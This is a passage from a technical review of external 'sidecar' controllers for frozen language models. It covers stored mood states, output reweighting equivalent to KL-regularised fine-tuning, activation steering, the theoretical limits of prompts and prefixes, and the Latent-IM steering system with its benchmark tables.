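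Suppose $m = 0.8$, the mood starts at zero with no speed, and a hostile user produces a steady reading of −0.5. On the first turn the speed is $0.2 \times (-0.5) = -0.10$, so the mood falls to −0.10. On the second turn, 0.8 of the old speed gives −0.08 and the remaining gap gives $0.2 \times (-0.4) = -0.08$, so the mood drops by 0.16 to −0.26. It reaches −0.44 on the third turn and overshoots the reading on the fourth, at −0.59. It continues down to −0.74 on the sixth turn, then swings back up to −0.39 on the thirteenth.

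Every value of $m$ strictly between 0 and 1 produces such swings. Combining the two equations gives

$$a_{t+1} = 2m\,a_t - m\,a_{t-1} + (1-m)\,s_t,$$

and with a constant reading the solution is an oscillation that shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$ per turn. One full swing takes about 14 turns at $m = 0.8$ and 28 at $m = 0.95$. A developer who wants the mood to settle without overshooting would do better with the support assistant's rule, which averages the old value with the new reading and so never passes a steady target. A state model can also be learned from data, as in *LATENT-IM*.

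Subaharan tested four versions with a 7-billion-parameter model in a scripted philosophical conversation of 25 turns. The script becomes hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Each version ran five times with different random seeds. An agent counted as recovered if its valence rose above zero after its lowest point. *Hysteresis* is the area between the falling and rising parts of the valence curve, which Subaharan uses to measure how much the mood depends on its past.

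| Version | Runs that recovered | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|
| No stored mood | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Stored mood, $m = 0$ | 5 of 5 | 4.36 |
| Stored mood, $m = 0.8$ | 5 of 5 | 6.85 |
| Stored mood, $m = 0.95$ | 0 of 5 | 21.19 |

Subaharan concludes that a persistent state makes recovery reliable, and that inertia buys stability at the price of responsiveness.

The main problem is that every number in the table describes the sidecar's own variable. An equation with momentum will produce a smooth curve almost regardless of what the generator writes. Nobody rated the agent's replies independently. Subaharan tried a fixed prompt with different moods and reports that the tone changed, but gives no figures. The five runs hardly differed, which Subaharan attributes mainly to the update rule, so they provide little more evidence about the generator than one run would.

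The comparison between the first two rows doesn't test memory either. With $m = 0$ the combined equation reduces to $a_{t+1} = s_t$, so the "stored" mood is just the previous turn's reading, without smoothing. The version without a stored mood differs mainly in that its readings never enter the prompt. If the generator's behavior explains the gap between 0 and 5 recoveries, the instruction added to the prompt is a more likely cause than persistence. The agent without a stored mood also stayed near zero throughout, so it had little to recover from. Its hysteresis is zero "by construction", whereas the $m = 0$ version scored 4.36 with a memory of one turn. The agent failed to recover at $m = 0.95$ partly because one swing takes longer than the whole conversation, and Subaharan accepts that a longer test might show a recovery.

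*Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small town of 25 agents over 12 hours and gave each agent a similar three-number mood that fades by half every two hours. The prompt describes the mood, and memories carry emotional labels. Three language models judged the conversations, and human linguists who rated a subset largely agreed with one of them. Compared with agents that had no mood, these agents showed better emotional continuity in eight of nine combinations of model and judge. Believability rose for GPT-5.2 and Grok but fell by 7% to 26% for GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because a small model exaggerates an emotion described in its prompt.

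This is better evidence that an external mood can change the text in ways people would notice. It doesn't isolate the effect of persistence, because the agents without a mood also lacked the emotional description in the prompt. Fu and colleagues removed components one at a time to separate their effects, but the published table is hard to use because it defines each difference as the full system's score minus the reduced system's, yet counts negative differences in the full system's favour.

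### Stability against responsiveness

Although Subaharan's experiment shows little about language models, the trade-off it describes applies to any stored state. More inertia makes the state less sensitive to misleading messages but slower to respond to important ones. For example, a tension score that barely moves when a customer makes one sarcastic joke will also barely move when the customer first mentions that the product injured someone.

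Zhu and Yuan tested the effect of outdated state in five scenarios with seven models. The user changed or withdrew the standing rule partway through. The models enforced the old rule in 74.3% of cases when the reminder still contained it, even though the user's correction was in the conversation, and in none when the reminder was up to date. Plain rereading has an advantage here because a correction enters the transcript as soon as the user writes it. A sidecar has to detect the correction first. If it fails to, its signal may override a generator that would otherwise have responded correctly.

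Measures of consistency can hide this problem. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked models to sort the information in a decision into facts, assumptions and emotional signals, and to carry the sorted list forward. In newer models, the rate of reversing an earlier decision fell from 0.385 to 0.069. Lee and Park did not measure whether the decisions were right, and they point out that a model can be consistently wrong. Their method needs only a prompt, so a developer who wants more stability doesn't necessarily need a sidecar.

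### A state machine against a careful prompt

The state is easier to update correctly when a task has a few definite stages. In *Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment*, Garcia, Cocola and Aceta (2026) built an assistant for workers who teach a robot arm by moving objects while it records them. The worker has to start a series, prepare the picking area, record one or more demonstrations and end the series. One version used a long prompt with the rules, examples and permitted actions. The other used a *state machine*, a program that is always in exactly one of a fixed set of stages and moves between them only under specified conditions.

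In the state-machine version, the language model first identifies the action the worker wants. Ordinary code checks whether the current stage allows that action and updates the stage. The model then runs again to write the reply, with the stage and the result of the check in its prompt. This fits the pattern of a sidecar with a text signal, except that the code can also block an action.

Garcia and colleagues ran 166 turns per model across five scenarios: normal use, an unsure worker, steps in the wrong order, long sessions, and vague or manipulative messages. A human reviewer judged whether each action was correct. The table shows averages across the five scenarios. "Thinking" means the model reasons in writing before it answers.

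| Model | Correct actions, prompt | Correct actions, state machine | Extra seconds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 4.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.93 | 4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.84 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 0.86 | 0.91 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, no thinking | 0.77 | 0.89 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 14B, thinking | 0.89 | 0.90 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, no thinking | 0.76 | 0.88 | 3.7 |
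| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.86 | 0.90 | 45.3 |

The state machine improved every average, by 0.01 to 0.30. With it, LLaMA 3.1 8B did better than any of the prompted models. Across the 40 comparisons in individual scenarios, the state machine won 29, tied four and lost seven. With an unsure worker, for instance, the prompted Qwen3 14B chose better actions in both modes, though the difference was only one or two turns out of 16.

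The models that did best with a prompt gained the least from the state machine, which suggests that today's much stronger models would gain little in average accuracy on a task this simple. The state-machine version also made two model calls per turn while the prompted version made one, so the gain can't be credited to the external state alone. A fairer comparison would have had the prompted model write down the current stage in one call and its reply in a second.

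One test suggests that code that checks each action is useful even when the model is given the correct state. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes 400 prompts in which Qwen3-8B worked with files, some locked, without code to check its actions. When the prompt included a correct table of each file's location and whether it was locked, the model checked a file 18 times instead of 155 and moved one 148 times instead of 79. A smaller share of its attempts broke the rules, but the number of violations per prompt did not fall because it acted more often. In Garcia and colleagues' design, the code can refuse a forbidden step however confident the model is.

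### What the generator already tracks

An external mood would be redundant if the language model maintained a good one itself. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such moods in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, averaged its activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave a vector for each emotion, whose strength they could measure at any token of a conversation.

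The readings followed the passage the model was processing. At the end of a user's message they mostly reflected the user's situation, and just before the reply they reflected the reply to come. When Sofroniew and colleagues chose messages that called for a reply in a different mood, the readings at these two points correlated at only 0.11. The reading just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the reply's emotional tone. They found no sign that the assistant had a mood of its own stored in persistent activity. In two much smaller models, *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) likewise found that traces of the user's emotion faded over the course of a reply, with anger and fear lasting longest.

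The model can still recover an earlier mood when needed. *Attention*, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens, gives it access to the emotional content it computed for them. In one test, a user wrote that a marriage had been going either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In the network's later layers, the difference in emotional content persisted through the identical text and was pronounced just before the reply. These representations also influence behaviour. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model read about an activity lowered its preference for that activity by an average of 303 points on a scale like that used for chess ratings.

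A developer who wants an agent to stay in one mood has a reason to store that mood as a number outside the network, where the developer's rule sets its value. The researchers found no persistent variable inside the network that a developer could read as the assistant's mood or hold fixed for fifty turns. The model reconstructs the relevant emotion from the context, so a long run of hostile messages can change it.

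The same study also gives a reason to be wary of such a number, because the generator can interpret a conversation much better than a simple sidecar can. In another test, a user cheerfully reported having taken Tylenol and no longer feeling pain. The "terrified" reading was higher for a life-threatening dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000. The two messages differ only in a digit, so a word-list tool like VADER would rate them equally pleasant. A sidecar that relied on VADER would give the generator the same cheerful mood in both cases, contradicting the generator's own interpretation of the dangerous one.

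A sidecar that steers activations can also leave information in the model's *cache*, the intermediate results it stores for tokens already processed to avoid recomputing them. Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that this cache normally contains nothing beyond the text, since the text and the weights determine it completely. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models describe two meaningless "zones" and added a pleasant or unpleasant vector to the activations for one of them. They then switched the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. In five of seven models, the steering robustly affected the choice through the cache alone, even when the text was identical and the model had written all of it without steering.

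A sidecar of this kind can therefore leave a mood in the generator that the sidecar's log doesn't show. If the developer resets the logged mood to zero, traces of it remain in the cache until the generator processes the conversation again with the steering off. Even then, any text the generator wrote while steered will still affect its later output.

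## What a control signal can do that a change of weights can do

A sidecar's stored state affects an agent only through the control signal. Even if the support assistant's tension score were right at every turn, the sidecar could replace fine-tuning only if some signal could make the frozen generator write what a fine-tuned one would. Whether such a signal exists depends on where it enters. A signal that changes the output probabilities can in theory match fine-tuning exactly, while one that enters as a prompt has provable limits.

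### The result of training, without the training

Developers who apply reinforcement learning to a language model usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, partly to avoid the ruined language of the negotiation experiments. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the original model's probability of reply $y$ in conversation $x$, and $r(x,y)$ the reward for that reply. Training searches for the model $q$ that maximises

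$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[r(x,y)\big] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\Big[\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

The second quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number $b$ sets how heavily it counts. The best possible $q$ is the original model with every reply reweighted by its reward:

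$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/b\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve for the reward, which gives $r = b \log (q^*/p) + b \log Z$, and put it into the objective. The terms in $p$ cancel and leave $b \log Z(x) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$. Only the divergence depends on $q$, and it is smallest, at zero, when $q = q^*$.

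Suppose the support assistant replies calmly to an angry customer with probability 0.2, and a calm reply earns a reward of 1 while any other reply earns 0. Setting $b = 0.5$ multiplies the weight of each calm reply by $e^2 \approx 7.39$. Calm replies then have a total weight of 1.48, compared with 0.8 for the rest, so their new probability is $1.48/2.28 = 0.65$. Halving $b$ raises this probability to 0.93.

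A sidecar can apply this reweighting to a frozen model, provided it can spread the correction over the reply, since the generator writes one token at a time. After the first $t$ tokens, define the *value* of the unfinished reply as

$$V(y_{1:t}) = b \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/b) \,\big|\, y_{1:t}\big],$$

where the average runs over all the ways in which the original model might finish it. The sidecar adds $V/b$ to the score (the log probability) of each candidate token and rescales. This multiplies the probability of the token actually written by $\exp\big((V(y_{1:t}) - V(y_{1:t-1}))/b\big)$. Over a whole reply the intermediate values cancel. The value at the end is the reward and the value at the start is $b \log Z$, so what remains is exactly $q^*$.

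In the example, suppose half the replies begin with "I" (as in "I'm sorry") and half with "You" (as in "You should have"), and that 36% of the "I" replies and 4% of the "You" replies are calm. The averages inside the logarithm are then 3.30 for "I" and 1.26 for "You", so the sidecar raises the probability of "I" from 50% to 72%. Its later corrections make 81% of the "I" replies and 24% of the "You" replies calm, so 65% of all replies are again calm.

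The equivalence also works in the other direction. Adding $\log(q/p)$ to the token scores of the original model $p$ reproduces any fine-tuned model $q$ that gives some probability to the same replies. This works because the sidecar could contain the whole fine-tuned model, so a sidecar is only worth having if its correction is easier to compute than the fine-tuned model itself. The correction for calmness probably is. For a mathematical proof, the value of an unfinished argument depends on how likely the model is to complete it correctly, and predicting that would take much of a mathematician's skill.

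Neither method can make a reply likely if the original model almost never writes it. At $b = 0.5$, a reply with a probability of one in a million rises to about seven in a million. Fine-tuning by imitation isn't limited in this way by the original model's probabilities, so a developer who has examples of the desired replies can use it to raise their probability further.

### Sidecars that change the output scores

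Kevin Yang and Dan Klein built an early sidecar of this kind, FUDGE, in 2021. They trained a small classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one would have a property such as a formal tone, and multiplied each candidate token's probability by the prediction. If the predictions were exact, then by Bayes' rule the output would follow the generator's own distribution over texts that have the property. With exact predictions for calmness (0.36 after "I", 0.04 after "You"), the assistant would begin with "I" 90% of the time and every reply would be calm. The reward formula gives the same result as $b$ approaches zero. Researchers still compare newer controllers, including *LATENT-IM*, with FUDGE.

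In proxy tuning, which Alisa Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, the correction comes from two small models, one fine-tuned and one not. If $\ell$ stands for a model's token scores, the large model samples from

$$\ell_{\text{large}} + \ell_{\text{small, tuned}} - \ell_{\text{small, untuned}}.$$

With small models a tenth the size of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, this method closed 88% of the gap between the large model and its own fine-tuned chat version. The derivation above explains why it works. If training has brought the small model to its optimum, the difference between the two small models' scores is the change in value divided by $b$. But that value is an average over the ways the small model would finish the reply, and the large model may finish it differently, so the correction would be approximate even if the small model's training had been perfect.

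Other methods estimate the value directly. Controlled decoding, which Sidharth Mudgal and colleagues at Google proposed in 2023, trains a scorer to predict the average reward of an unfinished reply, which is close to $V$ but not the same. Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads equally often to 1 and to 0. The scorer gives both the same score, but at $b = 0.5$ the correct factors are 2.7 and 4.2, because the exponential gives more weight to high rewards. Jin Peng Zhou and colleagues corrected this in 2025 with Q♯, a method that learns the value in the form the penalty requires.

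*Emotion-Aware LLM Adaptation for Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (Zhang, Sun and Song, 2026) applies the output route to emotion with EmoDiag, a small transformer beside the main model. Its encoder predicts from the conversation so far which emotional state the reply should express, and its decoder uses that prediction to adjust the language model's token scores. Zhang and colleagues report more empathetic replies than the baseline models produced, with diversity, fluency and relevance still high. Because the predicted emotion is an explicit variable, a developer could log or replace it, as with the tension score. However, it is a target for the next reply, so it doesn't give the agent a mood that lasts from one turn to the next.

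All these methods depend on an estimate of $V$, and strong control magnifies its errors. If the sidecar overestimates $V$ by 0.5 for some token, that token's weight is 2.7 times too large at $b = 0.5$ and 148 times too large at $b = 0.1$. The generator has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, so a few bad overestimates are likely at each step. Yang and Klein scored only the 200 most probable tokens, which saves time and excludes implausible ones. Strong control also leads the generator to produce text unlike the estimator's training data, and the estimator's errors are probably larger on such text.

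Running two 7-billion-parameter models beside a 70-billion-parameter one adds about a fifth to the computation for every token, whereas a fine-tuned model takes no more computation to run than the original.

A company that rents its generator may not see the scores. It can still approximate $q^*$ by requesting several complete replies and choosing one at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(r/b)$. For the support assistant, two drafts raise the probability of a calm reply from 0.20 to 0.32, and ten raise it to 0.57. The probability approaches 0.65 as the number of drafts grows, but ten drafts cost about ten times as much to generate as one.

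### Vectors that are weights in disguise

Many neural network layers compute $Wh + k$, where $h$ is the incoming activations, $W$ is a weight matrix and $k$ is a fixed vector called the *bias*. If a sidecar adds a constant steering vector $u$ to the output, the result is $Wh + (k + u)$, which is the same as changing the bias from $k$ to $k + u$. Constant activation steering is therefore a special case of changing the weights.

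Fine-tuning can produce the same result unintentionally. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of space when it reasons in writing. Syed changed only the weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and 139,750 of them, training on the model's own correct answers to practice problems. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights raised accuracy only to 16.3%.

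Qwen has no bias terms. The weights with the largest gradients multiply an activation that hardly changes from token to token, so the product is nearly constant and these weights acted as a bias. When Syed added three fixed vectors to the unedited model's activations, accuracy matched that from editing only such weights.

A weight change $\Delta W$ adds $(\Delta W)h$, which usually varies with the input, and a steering vector can then match it only if the vector varies too. A much-discussed experiment on the same Qwen model turned out to be a simple case. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the small model better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues presented this as a language model writing another network's weights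 directly, and predicted that models would soon take over that job from conventional training algorithms.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains what the edit does. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that loops. It averaged the activations for each kind and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction $u$ that corresponds to looping. Researchers commonly make steering vectors in this way. Astra then changed 64 columns of a weight matrix in each of two layers, always by a multiple of $u$. If $v$ holds those multiples, the edited layer computes

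$$(W + u v^{\top})h = Wh + (v \cdot h)\,u.$$

The edit adds a single vector, $u$, scaled by $v \cdot h$, which depends on the current activations. Astra picked the columns that contributed most to $u$ on looping text and reversed their effect, so that they pushed the model away from a loop whenever they were active. Editing every column along $u$ raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%, while editing along a random direction raised it to only 12.5%.

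Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, also identify the edit as context-dependent activation steering. They kept Astra's direction and trained the part that sets its strength, which improved the result further. Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for $v$ with an optimisation that takes a few minutes. That version changes an eighth as many weights and scores 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test.

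In terms of the general form, $v \cdot h$ is a state model with one number and no memory, and $u$ is the signal. A developer could run this controller beside the model, with a log of $v \cdot h$ and a switch to turn it off, or store it in the weights, and the replies would be the same. Ordinary networks contain many such mechanisms. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) points out that each neuron in a transformer's MLP layers (the layers that process each token separately) adds a fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's activation, and treats that vector as a steering vector that the context turns on.

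The Astra edit is weaker evidence that steering can add a skill, because the vector removed an obstacle to something the model could already do. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent test in which the unedited model already scored 44% to 52% with written reasoning switched off. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

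*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) proves a *first-order* equivalence for weight changes in general, which holds when the changes are small enough to ignore their products. A shift that varies with the input, added after an MLP layer, can then reproduce a small change to that layer's weights. In practice, Adila and colleagues added the shift slightly later, where the network combines the MLP's output with the vector that bypasses it. They computed the shifts with simple trained functions of the activations, and came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. The result is good evidence that activations are an adequate place to make a change. It doesn't show that a mood score and a hand-picked vector would do as well, because these shifts were trained on the tasks themselves, as one would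 fine-tune a model.

Changing weights and steering have different effects on a layer that outputs $x + F(x)$, where $F(x)$ is $x$ for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. The output has slope 1 for negative inputs and slope 2 for positive ones. Changing the weight on $F$ can alter only the slope for positive inputs. Steering multiplies the whole sum, so the second slope is always twice the first. Slopes of 3 and 4 therefore require both methods. Full fine-tuning can avoid some of these limits by changing how the layer computes $F$, but training the weights and the steering together still improved accuracy on real tasks by up to 3.8% over either alone.

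An exact match at one layer doesn't make the effect on the reply simple, because every later layer processes the result. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that produces four different behaviours at four strengths, so a developer who doubles the steering strength can't assume the assistant will just become twice as calm. Two methods that match on the training examples may also behave differently on other inputs. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* describes a method that fine-tunes a model towards a behaviour and, separately, towards its opposite, then steers the weights along the difference between the two weight changes. The resulting behaviour often generalised further than with activation steering.

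### How much one vector can carry

Early experiments showed that a constant vector can make a frozen model write a chosen sentence almost word for word. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) looks back on work from 2019 with frozen LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded transformers. An LSTM carries a summary of the text so far from one token to the next. Subramani and colleagues chose a sentence, added the same vector to that summary at every step, and adjusted the vector to make the sentence as probable as possible. They then had the network generate text from only the vector and a start marker. In their largest model, at least 99% of the tokens matched the original sentence.

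The vectors also recovered sequences of up to 28 randomly chosen tokens almost perfectly, so they were not just selecting sentences the network was already likely to produce. With a vocabulary of 20,234 tokens, each random token takes 14.3 bits to specify. A vector that recovers 28 of them therefore carries about 400 bits, compared with at most 43 for the ten symbols in Zhao and colleagues' negotiation agent.

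The method worked even better on GPT-2, a transformer, but the results depended heavily on where the vector was added. A vector added at the sixth layer scored 100 out of 100 for overlap with the original sentence, and 99.8 if it was applied only at the first token. The score fell to 34 when the vector was added to the input embeddings, and to 6.7 when it was added at the final output layer.

These results show that one vector can hold enough information to determine a short reply. They are less useful for building a sidecar, because the experimenters had to know each sentence beforehand and run a separate optimisation for it. Subramani notes that the LSTM vectors were not guaranteed to be useful for anything beyond reproducing their own sentences. In GPT-2, the difference between the average vectors for positive and negative restaurant reviews could reverse a sentence's sentiment, turning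 "very bland" desserts into "very tasty" ones. That was closer to what a sidecar needs, a direction that works on sentences nobody has chosen in advance.

### What a prompt cannot change

Text in a prompt enters the network as one vector per token. A *soft prompt* uses trained vectors instead, which need not correspond to any word, like the two artificial tokens in Li and colleagues' *Dialogue Action Tokens*. *Prefix-tuning* inserts trained vectors at every layer. A prefix can do anything a soft prompt can, and a soft prompt can do anything text can, so any limit on what a prefix can do also applies to soft prompts and text.

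Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found such a limit in the attention mechanism. When the network processes token $i$, it computes a match score $e_{ij}$ for every token $j$ it can draw on, and turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_r \exp(e_{ir})}.$$

A prefix vector $s$ adds one more term to the sum in the denominator. If the prefix takes a share $A'_{i0}$, each original share shrinks to $(1 - A'_{i0})A_{ij}$, and the output changes from $t_i$ to

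$$t'_i = (1 - A'_{i0})\,t_i + A'_{i0}\,W_V s,$$

where $W_V$ is one of the fixed weight matrices. Suppose that attention within a customer's message is 60% on "angry", 30% on "parcel" and 10% on "Friday". A prefix that takes half of it leaves 30%, 15% and 5%. "Angry" still gets twice as much as "parcel", whatever the prefix contains. Fine-tuning can change the matrices that produce the match scores, and so make the parcel matter more than the anger.

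Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills a model learned in pretraining but can't teach it a task that needs new patterns of attention. The number of trained parameters doesn't explain this limit, since fine-tuning the same number of parameters can be enough for the model to learn such a task.

This limit is exact for one attention layer with given inputs. In a deep network, the first layer's altered output feeds the second layer's match scores, so the ratios there can change. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes alter a model's attention considerably, and more so as they get longer, yet still perform badly. It therefore argues that rigid attention may not be the reason. This finding is compatible with the limit if the altered patterns come from the prefix's own share of attention and from deeper layers, but the theorem still doesn't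 adequately explain why prefixes perform badly in practice.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a coin-flipping example that suggests a limit of prompting. Suppose a model has been trained to predict flips of coins with every possible bias, all equally likely, and a developer wants it to predict flips of a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. A text prompt can only show the model more flips, which concentrate its estimate around a single bias instead of two. After ten heads in a row, the right prediction for the next flip is about 80% heads, but the unprompted model gives 92%. Soft prompts improved predictions in the experiments but did not overcome this limit. Fine-tuning is more flexible because it can change how the model updates its estimate.

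These limits still hold for fixed weights, although two later theorems seem to contradict them. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function if it gets a suitable prefix. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. Both theorems concern transformers with suitable weights. A computer can run any program because its processor was designed to, but nobody designed a downloaded language model to run prefixes. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) demonstrates a limit for fixed weights by constructing small sets of examples that a given single-layer transformer can't memorise with any soft prompt.

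The limits in these theorems matter when an advisor is supposed to make a generator perform a skill it lacks. They don't determine how well a sidecar that sends text will work with a modern chat model, which has already learned to follow a huge range of instructions. Asking such a model for a calm reply, for example, requires no new pattern of attention.

### Principle and approximation

Much of the gap between a sidecar and a fine-tuned model comes from approximation. An output sidecar with full access to the scores and an exact value estimate would match fine-tuning, and better estimators bring it closer. Activation steering can also come close if the vector varies with the input, although a simple shift at one point in the network can't reproduce every weight change. Prompts and prefixes are limited in principle, because changing the weights of some networks lets them do tasks that no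 prefix can make them do.

A sidecar can use private state, such as the secret word in Hangman, to change the model's probabilities for the same text, which no fixed set of weights can do. A developer could get the same effect by switching between several sets of fine-tuned weights during the conversation, but the program that decides when to switch would itself be a controller outside the model.

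## Control through the model's activations

A steering vector that varies with the input can come close to matching fine-tuning. Adila and colleagues used training on the task to determine how the vector should vary. A sidecar instead sets the vector according to its state, for example by adding a "calm" vector whenever tension exceeds 0.4. It has to select the right behaviour and then get the frozen generator to produce it. Latent-IM, which Avsian and colleagues built to control the conversational moves of speech models, does both. It is the closest test so far of a stateful sidecar against fine-tuning.

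### Finding a vector and adding it

A developer can find a "calm" vector as Astra found its looping direction, by subtracting the generator's average activations on other replies from its average on calm ones. For activations $h$ at one layer and steering strength $\alpha$, the recipe is

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{calm}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) describes this method, in which the strength may vary by layer and token. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), researchers in 2023 subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for an opposing prompt, and in 2024 others averaged over many examples to get a more stable direction. Some researchers instead use the main axis along which contrasting texts differ, or extract a vector from worked examples of a task.

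The rule for when to add the vector can be simple. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026), when a sound detector detects that the user has started to speak over the model, the program adds a vector that moves the model from talking towards listening.

Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, controlled a chat character's mood by changing the activation of a single neuron. They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, ranked the neurons of Qwen3.5-4B by how differently they responded to the two kinds of reply, and tested the leading candidates. Raising the chosen neuron's activation made the character more distant. They then used a fixed schedule, in place of a state model, to time the character's switches between cool and warm. Three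 language models rated the replies without access to the schedule. By their ratings, 18 to 21 of the 24 planned switches went in the intended direction, compared with 7 to 9 when the same schedule was applied to a randomly chosen neuron.

Subaharan's mood experiment lacked this kind of evidence because it measured only the sidecar's own variable. The control worked mainly in making replies more distant. On a scale from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (distant), cool turns averaged 3.1 to 3.4. Warm turns scored about 1.5, close to the unsteered character, which was already eager. The human check had only one recorded reviewer, who judged many pairs of replies to be about equally distant.

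### How Latent-IM works

Latent-IM takes part in conversations where one person guides another. In MapTask, the largest of its three datasets, a "giver" describes a route and a "follower" draws it on a slightly different map. Latent-IM plays the follower, which can make five moves: acknowledge ("okay"), check ("so I go left?"), query ("where do I go?"), explain ("I don't have that") and reply ("yes").

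The controller has about half a million parameters. After each turn $\tau$, it averages the frozen model's activations over that turn at one layer and updates its state:

$$z_\tau = a_\tau \odot z_{\tau-1} + b_\tau.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in the old state is multiplied by its own factor, between 0 and 1, which sets how much of it is kept. Both $a_\tau$ and $b_\tau$ depend on the new activations. The support assistant's tension rule has the same form, with $a$ fixed at 0.5 and $b$ equal to half the anger rating. A final layer turns the state into a probability for each move. The controller picks the most probable move, and the program adds that move's vector at every token of the response.

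Avsian and colleagues took the move vectors from the MapTask training conversations. They ran the human followers' turns through the model and recorded how its activations changed between the last token before the response and the first token of it. For each move $m$ they then computed

$$w_m \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\nu_m - \nu_{\neg m}),$$

where $\nu_m$ is the average change for that move, $\nu_{\neg m}$ is the average for the other moves, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the changes vary within each group. This improves on a plain difference of averages by favouring reliable differences. Suppose the averages differ by 1 in one coordinate with a variance of 4, and by 0.5 in an unrelated one with a variance of 0.25. The plain difference is (1, 0.5), which points mostly along the noisy coordinate. Dividing by the variances gives (0.25, 2), which points mostly along the steady one.

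The layer and strength matter as much as the direction. For each move, Avsian and colleagues tried every layer on training conversations, then five strengths, and kept the setting that most increased the move's probability according to an automatic classifier. They rejected strengths at which more than a tenth of the responses broke down. In a test on MapTask with one of the three speech models, these settings produced the intended move 65% of the time, compared with 33% without steering. Steering at an early layer reduced the rate to 25%, and doubling a moderate strength lowered it from 64% to 55%.

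Another vector controls response length. It points from turns where the same speaker spoke next to turns where the other person did. Responses averaged 71.3 words at strength −1, 24.9 at 0, and 10.4 at 1.

A fixed rule, the *gate*, turns off steering in cases where it worked badly during training. The gate applies the move vector to every move except reply, which the model produces more reliably without steering. It applies the length vector only to acknowledgements, queries and replies, which people usually make in two or three words. A length vector strong enough to shorten explanations cut their success rate from 0.76 to 0.28.

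### The tie with fine-tuning

In the first test of production, Avsian and colleagues gave every method the move that the human follower had made. The steered models produced that move 60.0% of the time on average. The unsteered models, which were not told the move, produced it 34.4% of the time. The best alternative scored 49.6%. It showed the model ten examples, generated ten candidate responses and preferred those that a classifier assigned to the right move. FUDGE, which adjusts token probabilities, scored 35.1%.

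In the full test, each system had to work out the move itself. A response counted as correct if the classifier gave it the same label as the human's response. The table shows the percentage of correct responses, averaged over the three speech models.

| Dataset | Test turns | Unsteered | Prompt control | LoRA fine-tuning | Latent-IM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTask | 2,705 | 33.5 | 25.6 | 45.9 | 39.4 |
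| FindTask | 156 | 27.6 | 34.2 | 38.5 | 48.7 |
| CReST | 319 | 42.1 | 23.0 | 55.5 | 52.6 |
| Average of the three | | 34.4 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 46.9 |

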